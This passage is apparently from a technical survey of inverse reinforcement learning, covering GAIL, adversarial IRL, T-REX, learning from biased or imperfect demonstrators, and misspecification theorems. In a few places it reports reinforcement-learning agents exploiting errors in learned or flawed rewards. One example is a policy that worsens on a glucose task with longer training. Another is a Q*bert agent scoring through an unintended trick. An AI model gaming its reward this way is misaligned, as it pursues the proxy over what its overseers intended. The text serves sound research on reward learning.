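The expert's reward affects this formula only through the expert's behaviour. The discriminator's scores also depend on the learner's current mistakes. Suppose the learner in the two-state problem starts by choosing actions at random. Its occupancies are 2.75 for each action in L and 2.25 for each action in R. The best discriminator gives 0.8 for staying in R, 0.27 for switching in L and 0 for the two actions the expert never takes. Switching in L gets a low score, although the expert always does it, because the learner spends too much time in L.

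Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's output D is 1/2 for every action they take, so each of those actions earns the same reward, −log(1 − D) = log 2. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so nobody could use this discriminator to train another agent or to find out what the expert wanted. Fu and colleagues give this as the reason GAIL does not recover a reward.

Before convergence, the discriminator can still learn something about the task. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball, reports that the discriminator's score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, and the expert's training reward included a term for staying near it. But the learner trained with this discriminator played badly. It drifted passively towards the centre and scored only 1.14 goals for each goal it conceded in self-play,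 compared with 1.05 for behavioural cloning.

As an imitation method, GAIL worked well on simulated robots. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine control tasks and nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder ones. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid body, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. On one task, Reacher, behavioural cloning needed less demonstration data than GAIL. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as it had taken to train the expert on the true reward. That is a lot of practice, but it is roughly what solving one reinforcement learning problem takes, whereas the classical algorithms solved a new one for every candidate reward.

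### Adversarial IRL: separating the reward from its shaping

A different discriminator can keep the reward. In another 2016 paper, Finn, Christiano and colleagues showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to adversarial training if the discriminator for a path τ has the form

D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ))

Only f is learned, since the policy's probability for each path, π(τ), is known and enters the formula directly. When D reaches 1/2, f(τ) must equal log π(τ). This value varies from path to path, so f retains the information about behaviour that GAIL's discriminator loses at convergence.

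Fu and colleagues were the first to implement this, and it failed on every task they tried except balancing a pendulum. Classifying whole paths gives noisy estimates, and the discriminator overfitted easily. They therefore applied the same formula to single actions, replacing f(τ) with f(s,a) and π(τ) with π(a|s).

At convergence, f(s,a) is the log probability that the expert takes a in s. For a soft-optimal agent this equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The advantage is a valid reward for the expert's policy because it is the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term, but it depends on the original dynamics.

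The two-state problem shows how this can go wrong. With x = 0 and y = 1, a soft-optimal expert moves to R, or stays there, with probability 0.71, so f is −0.34 for those actions and −1.24 for the others. Suppose L is then rewired so that "stay" leads to R and "switch" leads back to L. An agent with the true reward would choose "stay" and go to R, but an agent trained on f would choose "switch" forever, because f still gives "switch" the higher reward in L.

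Fu and colleagues' remedy, adversarial IRL, splits f into two parts, each computed by its own function:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h is meant to absorb the shaping, leaving the reward in g. In the example, f is −0.34 for moving from L to R and −1.24 for staying in L. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.9(h(R) − h(L)) = 0.9, so h(R) − h(L) = 1. Moving from L to R and staying in R have the same f, so g(R) − g(L) is also 1, which is the true difference, y − x. Only a constant added to both rewards remains unknown.

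Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the value function up to a constant, under the following conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned g depends only on the state too.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The dynamics are "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all the states.
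- Training finds the optimal f, which also requires a soft-optimal expert.

Some simple environments fail the condition on links. A chess knight always moves to a square of the opposite colour, so no square can lead to both a black and a white square. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 10 from that of every white square would not change the knight's behaviour, because the 9 and the discounted 10 cancel on every pair of moves. Adversarial IRL could return either the original reward or the altered one. A king would behave very differently under the two, because it can stay on one colour by moving diagonally.

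Fu and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theory where they could check it. They generated random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, in which only one state had a reward. A g that depended only on the state recovered the true reward, but one that could also depend on the action recovered a shaped version, which produced policies only slightly better than random when the dynamics changed.

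In a larger test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its remaining legs. The new policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL had learned on the intact ant. The learned reward captured some of the goal, but much less than the true reward did. In this test g was linear and only h was a neural network.

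Restricting the reward g to depend only on the state can make imitation worse. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 when g could also depend on the action and 892 when it could not, compared with 1,811 for the expert. Where transfer did not matter, Fu and colleagues used the unrestricted version, which performed about as well as GAIL.

### The 2018 attempt at Atari

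The standard input for an Atari game is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 state variables for the humanoid in the robot simulator. Tucker and colleagues adapted adversarial IRL to this input by using convolutional networks, which are designed for images, for both the policy and the reward. Reinforcement learning that was given the game's score already beat human players on most Atari games, but the adapted method did not beat random play on any game they tried.

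One cause was that the discriminator overfitted. It was trained on only 1,024 time steps of the learner's play at a time, and its input had so many pixels that it could memorise the demonstrations instead of learning what good play looks like. When Tucker and colleagues tested it on new games by the same expert, it often classified them as the learner's.

They tried three remedies. First, they trained the discriminator on a larger set of the learner's games, including games played by earlier policies. Second, they rescaled the rewards to a fixed mean and spread after each discriminator update, so that the policy did not have to adjust to a drifting scale. Third, they compressed each frame for the discriminator with an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode its input as a short list of numbers and reconstruct the input from it. They built one that assigns each pixel to a type of object,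 because ordinary autoencoders tended to erase small objects such as the ball in Pong.

On Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks with a paddle, the method came close to the expert after eight demonstrations. The larger training set helped most, and the autoencoder did not improve the score. On Enduro, an Atari racing game, the original version scored zero. With the larger training set, the method learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and it scored some points, compared with more than 400 for the expert. The autoencoder greatly reduced overfitting on Enduro, so overfitting was probably not the only obstacle.

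Later methods learned to play some Atari games. Some used ranked demonstrations, while *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (Yu, Lyu and Tsang, 2020) rewarded the agent for reaching states that a model of the game predicted poorly. Using a recording of play up to the first lost life, this agent beat the expert on six games. But such a reward helps the agent explore and does not estimate what the expert wanted.

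Adversarial methods still need precautions like those used in 2018. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial IRL to language models. It also keeps old samples for the discriminator, which it updates several times for every policy update.

### Starting from states the expert visited

Sampling removed the need to enumerate the states, but the learner still has to find good behaviour by trial and error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved how long this can take in the worst case, where the learner has to find the expert's path through a tree with |A| branches at each of T steps. Standard IRL can need a number of interactions proportional to |A|ᵀ just to bring the gap between the learner's value and the expert's down to half the maximum possible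 value. With two actions and 30 steps, |A|ᵀ is about a billion.

The demonstrations show which states are worth visiting, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner in those states. One of their algorithms works backwards. It places the learner in states the expert reached at the last step and chooses a policy for that step. It then moves back one step, places the learner in states the expert reached there, tries an action and follows the policies already chosen to the end. It repeats this until it reaches the first step. The learner compares actions at one step at a time instead of searching for whole paths. For a fixed error per step, doubling the horizon from 30 to 60 multiplies the bound on interactions by 16, while the number of paths in the tree rises from a billion to a billion billion.

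The drawback is that the learner gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. An early error can take it to states the expert never visited, and in the worst case the total loss grows with T², as in behavioural cloning, rather than with T, as in standard IRL. The new algorithm can still do better than cloning because it tries out the consequences of each action. Suppose the expert walks along the middle of three rows, the bottom row is bad and the learner's later policy sometimes slips down a row. Cloning copies the expert and stays in the middle, while Swamy and colleagues' learner finds by trial that it may slip and moves to the top row first.

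The practical algorithm, FILTER, starts some runs from the expert's states and others from the usual starting states. In tests with 25 demonstrations on simulated walking robots and mazes, it found good policies much faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of five environments. Starting every run from the expert's states worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hardest. Starting only half the runs there worked better for walking, perhaps because a robot also has to learn to accelerate from rest.

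FILTER needs a simulator that can start from any state, which is usually impossible with a physical robot. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests giving low estimated values to actions that lead away from the expert's states, so that the learner has no reason to try them. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's transitions to the learner's stored experience. Other methods, such as IQ-Learn, learn action values and compute the reward from them.

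All these techniques reduce the computation needed for imitation. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee, like Abbeel and Ng's, covers the learner's performance but not the reward it finds.

### Matching behaviour over short horizons

Another way to save computation is to plan only a short distance ahead. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the learner with the expert over K steps at a time, where K is much smaller than the length of the task. They assume that the cost of each step is a state cost g(x;θ), computed by a small neural network, plus a fixed quadratic cost for large control inputs. At each time step, the algorithm

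1. samples many sequences of K control inputs around its current plan and simulates each from the current state;
2. weights each sequence by roughly the exponential of minus its total cost, so that cheap sequences count most;
3. updates θ to lower the cost of the expert's next K states and raise the weighted average cost of the sampled ones; and
4. takes the weighted average of the control inputs as its new plan, carries out the first step and moves on.

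Step 3 is the guided cost learning update for a short stretch of the task. It uses only the states in the demonstrations, so the observer does not need to know the expert's actions.

The choice of K strongly affects both the final score and the number of simulator steps needed. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot with tasks of 1,000 steps, the expert scored about 3,220. With K = 5 the learner improved quickly but stopped at 1,100. With K = 20 it passed 3,000 in under a million simulator steps, and with K = 100 it reached almost the same score but needed more than ten million. A short horizon can also distort the learned cost. If the expert is heading for a goal 50 steps away and the model plans only five steps ahead, it can explain the behaviour only by assigning low cost to the states along the way.

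Xu and colleagues prove that if the learner's and the expert's K-step behaviour differ by less than ε in Kullback–Leibler divergence at every step, then the total variation distance between the distributions of states they visit is less than T√(ε/2), where T is the number of steps in the task. Total variation can never exceed 1, so for a task of 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if ε is below two millionths. The bound grows in proportion to T, which is still better than the T² growth for behavioural cloning.

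Their hardest test was a driving game with images of 96 by 96 pixels. The learner reached 40% of the expert's score, mainly because it drove too slowly. Another recent method, f-IRL, reached 9%, and GAIL and adversarial IRL scored nothing.

### Training a new agent on the learned reward

In adversarial training, the reward only has to correct the current policy. Early on, a walking robot falls over often, and the discriminator learns to penalise falling. Once the robot stops falling, the discriminator gets no new examples of it and may lose the penalty. The reward would then give no useful guidance to a new agent that starts by falling. Fu and colleagues write in an appendix that rewards from the end of training are hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

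Xu and colleagues tested learned rewards more directly. They learned each reward from demonstrations in a noise-free simulator, then used it to train a policy in a simulator that added random noise to the controls. The table gives the results for the highest noise level, as fractions of the expert's noise-free score. The last column is the expert's score at that noise level, calculated from their results.

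| Task | Receding-horizon IRL | f-IRL | Adversarial IRL | Expert with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Hopper | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Walker | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The low scores on Ant are little evidence of the rewards' quality, since the expert itself could hardly move with so much noise. On LunarLander, adversarial IRL reached 0.74 without noise, so its reward was good enough for the original conditions but not for the noisy ones. On Hopper it had already failed without noise, at 0.01. Receding-horizon IRL did much better, but Xu and colleagues warn that its cost function may depend on the planner used to learn it.

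More recent evidence is mostly indirect. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) attributes unreliable reward recovery to adversarial training, which is unstable and sensitive to settings, and proposes limiting how far the reward can move in each update. *TAD* (2026) started with a robot policy trained on demonstrations by supervised learning and tried to improve it. Further training with a reward from an adversarial IRL discriminator left the success rate about the same, at 26.2% of trials. Random numbers in place of rewards produced a temporary peak of 42% during training, so a brief improvement is poor evidence that a learned reward works. The experiment could not show whether the learned reward or the policy training caused the lack of improvement.

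Rewards learned from human feedback have a similar weakness. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), McKinney and colleagues showed in 2023 that such rewards can fail to train a new policy from a different random starting point. The 2025 paper instead uses feedback to correct a flawed hand-written reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the original, which gave it more time to exploit errors in the reward.

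*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) avoids adversarial training and produces its reward only at the end. Policies trained on that reward were the best or close to the best in most of the maze and kitchen tasks tested. For two higher-dimensional tasks, pushing an object and turning a pen with a robot hand, the paper checks only whether the reward scored good trajectories above bad ones. This test is easier because the trajectories are fixed in advance, whereas an agent in training can learn to reach states where the reward is wrong.

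## Agents that do not act optimally

Sampling and neural networks reduced the computation IRL needs, but these methods still assume that the agent acts optimally or makes random mistakes, whereas human errors are often systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that explains the smoking as a preference may predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value, and more demonstrations would only increase the probability it assigns to that preference.

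### Models with particular errors built in

Evans and colleagues modelled two kinds of error, false beliefs and inconsistent discounting. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. No constant discount factor explains both choices, because the first requires a daily γ below 0.909 and the second requires one above it. Hyperbolic discounting explains both by multiplying a reward delayed by d days by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the agent discounts. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, less than the immediate $100. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now, more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days.

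An agent like this changes its mind as time passes, so its behaviour depends on whether it expects to do so. Evans and colleagues call an agent "Naive" if it assumes it will keep to its plan, and "Sophisticated" if it predicts its own later choices correctly. Suppose a vegetarian meal is worth 14 and a doughnut 6, with k = 1. The doughnut shop is three steps away and the vegetarian café is two steps beyond it. At the start, the café is worth 14/6 = 2.3 and the doughnut 6/4 = 1.5, so a Naive agent sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 14/3 = 4.7, so the agent goes in. A Sophisticated agent foresees this and takes a seven-step route that avoids the shop, because the café by that route is worth 14/8 = 1.75 at the start, still more than the doughnut's 1.5.

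If the doughnut is worth 6, the Naive agent's path implies that the café is worth more than 9, or the agent would not have headed for it, and less than 18, or it would have walked past the doughnut shop. In the version that Evans and colleagues used, another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to the starting point, so the path is inefficient whichever food the agent prefers. A model without inconsistent discounting has to treat the path as noise.

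Their method puts a prior on the agent's rewards, beliefs, type (consistent, Naive or Sophisticated), discount parameter k and noise level, and infers them jointly using Bayes' theorem. In one test, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the long way round on the café trip. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three paths, 54% judged that the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split.

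False beliefs can also explain an agent's behavior. If an agent takes the long route and the noodle shop on it is closed, the agent may have been avoiding temptation, or it may have been heading for noodles without knowing the shop was closed. People who wrote their own explanations of such paths mentioned mistaken beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the method also ranked temptation lower.

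This approach makes the computational problem worse. Evans and colleagues calculated the posterior exactly on a grid of parameter values, which requires computing a plan for every candidate agent. Ten values for each of five parameters would give 100,000 agents. The approach also works only if the agent's true error is among those in the model.

### Why behaviour cannot separate the planner from the reward

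Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who has not listed an agent's possible errors in advance cannot infer them from behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), which many pairs of planner and reward produce.

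In the two-state problem, the agent switches in L and stays in R. All of these pairs explain that behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 0 in L, 1 in R |
| Minimises total reward | 0 in L, −1 in R |
| Switches in L and stays in R whatever the reward | Any reward at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for the others |

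The third row is enough to prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. The second row shows that a perfect maximiser of R behaves identically to a perfect minimiser of −R. A similar equivalence holds for a biased planner p. If −p is the planner that produces, for every reward, the policy p would produce for its negative, then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R.

Watching the agent in more environments cannot distinguish the two pairs, because they predict the same behavior in every environment, though it can reduce other kinds of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, some compatible reward makes the policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

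When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Adding two minus signs to a program for (p, R) gives a program for (−p, −R), so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a reward from its opposite. Preferring simple pairs even favours some of the useless ones. Any program for a planner and a reward also yields the policy, if one applies the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that explains it, and a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a program for the pair in the third or fourth row.

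A realistic account of a person probably needs a longer program. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the strength of such effects for each person and product. It would also have to include which behaviour counts as a mistake, but people from different cultures disagree about that, and people even disagree with their own earlier answers.

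This last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic pair is the shortest. The result about opposite rewards requires only that the language can express a minus sign briefly.

People nevertheless regularly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small set of them into IRL. Evans and colleagues had in effect done so already by modelling agents that may be impatient, mistaken or noisy but do not try to minimise their reward.

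### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well biases can be learned under a few weak assumptions. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A model that allows only random errors cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish late. Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases by using a neural network in place of the planner.

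They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments, which is a strong assumption because people have special habits for particular tasks. It also leaves the problem of opposite rewards unsolved, so they tried two further assumptions. In the easier version, the observer already knows the agent's reward in some of the tasks. The algorithm then

1. trains the network on those tasks until it turns the known rewards into the agent's policies; and
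2. keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards in the remaining tasks until the network's output matches the agent's policies there.

In the harder version, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The network starts as a model of a noisily rational agent, and training then adapts it to the agent's behaviour.

The network was a value iteration network, whose layers perform approximate Bellman updates. Because every step is differentiable, gradient descent can be used to infer the reward from the policy. The simulated agents moved around small grids with good and bad squares, and sometimes slipped sideways. Some agents discounted hyperbolically, some over- or underestimated the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

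Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, Shah and colleagues found that the network's approximate planning added much more error than learning the bias removed. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, IRL would need to combine data with knowledge of particular human biases. A more accurate network planner could change this result by removing the main source of error, but the assumptions would still be needed.

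### How much error the standard models tolerate

If no model of a person is exactly right, the size of the resulting error matters. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which mismatches between an agent's behavior and each of the three standard models are tolerable. They suppose an observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the agent's policy perfectly under the assumed model. They ask whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order. The ranking matters if someone will use the reward to compare policies that are not optimal.

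| Assumed model | Mismatches that leave the optimal policies right | Mismatches that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The agent may choose in any way that makes the optimal actions the most likely ones | Only a wrong noise level |
| Soft-optimal | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most tolerant because an observer who uses it infers that more frequent actions are better. Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions 60% of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with α = 1 infers that the better action's Q-value is always log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the other's. This gap is usually the wrong size but has the right sign, so the observer still infers the correct optimal policy.

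The model fails when the agent's most frequent action is not the best one, which can happen with a soft-optimal agent. Two of the three routes from A to B share their first road. If the separate route is better than the others by 0.5, a soft-optimal driver chooses it with probability e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 2) = 0.45 and takes the shared road with probability 0.55. An observer who assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational wrongly concludes that the shared road leads to the best route. Conversely, when all three routes are equally good, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the separate one twice as often as either of the others, so an observer who assumes the driver is soft-optimal infers that it is better by log 2, or 0.69.

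These results classify a recovered reward only as right or wrong. In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how wrong it can be. The distance they use between two rewards ignores potential shaping and scale. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for most pairs.

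By this measure, a tiny change in behaviour can make the recovered reward as wrong as possible. In the two-state problem, if the rewards are 1 in L and 1.02 in R, a Boltzmann-rational agent with α = 1 chooses to go to R, or stay there, 50.45% of the time. Swapping the rewards lowers this to 49.55%. The policies differ by less than one percentage point, but the rewards are opposites, at a distance of 1. An observer would need to see about 50,000 choices before the difference between 50.45% and 50% amounted to two standard errors. Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny change in behaviour can have this effect on the recovered reward in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models.

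However, the distance does not reflect how strongly the agent prefers one state to another. The agent in this example is nearly indifferent, so it would lose only 0.02 per step if a machine sent it to the wrong state. The theorem is more worrying when a small change in behaviour comes from a bias rather than indifference.

Experimental results are less extreme. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models of the agent can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

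### Wrong discounts and wrong dynamics

The observer can also be wrong about the agent's discount factor. Suppose an agent passes up a reward of 1 now for a larger one three steps later. If its discount factor is 0.9, the later reward need only exceed 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 infers that the later reward exceeds 1/0.5³ = 8.

If the later reward is really worth 2, the analyst's estimate of 8 still predicts the original choice correctly, because the errors in the reward and the discount factor cancel at a delay of three steps. They no longer cancel when the delay changes. If the agent can have 3 now or the later reward after one step, it takes the 3, because the later reward is worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to it. The analyst values the later reward at 0.5 × 8 = 4 and predicts that the agent will wait. A machine that combined the inferred reward of 8 with the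 correct discount factor would make the same mistake even at the original delay, because it would value the later reward at 0.729 × 8 = 5.8, which is more than 3.

The analyst can also err in the other direction. An impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would choose a reward of 1 now over a reward of 5 three steps later, which is worth 0.63 to it. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the later reward is at most 1.37.

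These are large errors in the discount factor, but a small error can also be harmful in the worst case. Skalse and Abate, who had presumed otherwise in 2023, showed in 2024 that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the recovered reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. This holds for every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three standard ones, unless the agent's actions do not affect where it goes.

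Skalse and Abate explain the reason with an agent that can go from A to C directly or through B. If the reward for going from A to B rises by 900 and the reward for going from B to C falls by 1,000, the changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. Two agents with this discount factor, one with the original reward and one with the altered reward, behave identically, so an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 has to infer the same reward for both. But at 0.91 the altered reward makes the route through B worse by 10, which can outweigh the rest of the agent's reward. If the two true rewards are nearly opposite by the observer's measure, any single inferred reward is about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them.

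The smaller the error in the discount factor, the more the rewards have to be altered. To shift a decision by 10 with an error of 0.001, the rewards would have to change by about 10,000. An observer with good reason to rule out such rewards could therefore do better than the theorem suggests. In the extreme case where only one transition has a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. But the observer has to know that the true reward is in the restricted class.

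Small errors about the dynamics can be just as harmful if the reward depends on where the agent lands. On a grid where the agent slips, the action "right" might move it straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so the agent behaves the same under either if the rewards for the other directions follow the same pattern. But an observer who believes that the agent never slips, or who uses the recovered reward on a grid without slipping, needs to know the reward for the straight move, which is positive in one case and negative in the other.

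Skalse and Abate recommend checking recovered rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

One such kind of data is a ranking of possibly poor demonstrations from worst to best, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) use in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Most IRL methods infer a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a learner trained on it repeats the demonstrator's failures. Brown and colleagues instead infer a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. A learner trained on this reward can continue the improvement beyond the best demonstration.

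Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network r_θ(s) to predict the ranking. If R_i and R_j are the total predicted rewards of two demonstrations, the model's probability that j is better is

P(j better than i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

The loss is −log P, summed over pairs in which j ranks higher. If the network gives the better demonstration a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 2, then P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Raising the better total to 5 reduces the loss to 0.05. To get more training examples, Brown and colleagues compare short clips from the demonstrations and label the clip from the higher-ranked one as better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a higher-ranked demonstration can include moments of poor play.

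Learning the reward this way is ordinary supervised classification. It requires no planning, no model of the dynamics and no record of the agent's actions. A single run of reinforcement learning then produces a policy. This made the method practical for Atari games, where adversarial IRL had failed a year earlier.

For each of eight games, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from different stages of a reinforcement learning agent's training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the on-screen score from the reward network. The table compares the results with those of GAIL, which received ten demonstrations from the best of these stages.

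| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero. Brown and colleagues also checked the learned reward by comparing predicted and true scores on play much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and less well for the other three. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning. In Q*bert, it extrapolated poorly, yet the agent achieved its highest score relative to the demonstrations. It found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had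 shown.

Some of the improvement may also have come from the agent staying alive longer. Before training the policy, Brown and colleagues passed the predicted rewards through a function whose output is always positive, so every extra moment of play added to the total reward.

The ranking contains information that the demonstrations lack. It rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal but would score all the demonstrations equally. It also rules out the opposite of the true reward, which would reverse the ranking. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, using the ranking is a normative assumption, because the observer trusts that whoever made it judged by the true reward. The poor demonstrations also help, because they train the network on many states that a good player would never visit.

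T-REX can learn from imperfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. When online workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their judgements agreed with the true scores for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On the robots, it also worked when Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations only by when the agent had produced them, assuming that an agent improves during training.

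Later methods produce the ranking automatically. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, D-REX, which copies the demonstrator by behavioural cloning, adds increasing noise to the copy and assumes that more noise means worse performance. The paper's own method also uses the distance between the noisy policies to estimate how much worse one is than another, and Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between their learned reward and the true one.

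### Combining demonstrators who are all imperfect

A ranking is of little use when several demonstrators are equally good but have different skills. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, adapt the feasible reward set to this case. The observer declares a limit, εₖ, on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible performance. The method then keeps every reward that satisfies

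(best possible average reward) − (demonstrator k's average reward) ≤ εₖ for every k

The average weights later steps less, according to the discount factor. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, because a limit of 0.1 would otherwise have no fixed meaning. The constraints are linear, as in Ng and Russell's program. The method assumes nothing about the pattern of the demonstrator's mistakes.

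In the two-state problem, suppose that x and y add up to 1. A demonstrator starts in L, leaves it with probability 1/3 at each step and then stays in R. With γ = 0.9, its average reward is 0.25x + 0.75y. If R is the better state, the best possible average is 0.1x + 0.9y, so the demonstrator falls short by 0.15(y − x). If L is better, the best policy is to stay there, and the shortfall is 0.75(x − y). Assuming that the shortfall is at most 0.15 allows every reward with y above x, but rules out those in which x exceeds y by more than 0.2. The observer can therefore learn that L is not much better than R without assuming that the demonstrator is optimal.

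Which rewards the method keeps depends on the limit. If the observer set it to 0.75, every reward would pass. A limit of 0.05 would exclude x = 0, y = 1, under which the demonstrator falls short by 0.15, even if that were the true reward. Kim and colleagues' theorems therefore assume that the limits are high enough to keep the target rewards in the set.

Each extra demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink. Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward still in the set. One bound is small if the demonstrators' declared limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and actions about as often as the optimal policy does.

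The other bound requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's constraint rules it out. No demonstrator, or mixture of them, has to be close to optimal, but together they must cover enough of the task, and the declared limits must be close to their real shortfalls. A finite number of demonstrators is enough. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and a ranking method keep a fixed error while the first bound becomes arbitrarily small.

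The remaining set still contains useless rewards, such as a constant reward. The method therefore picks the reward in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a policy known to be bad, such as random behaviour.

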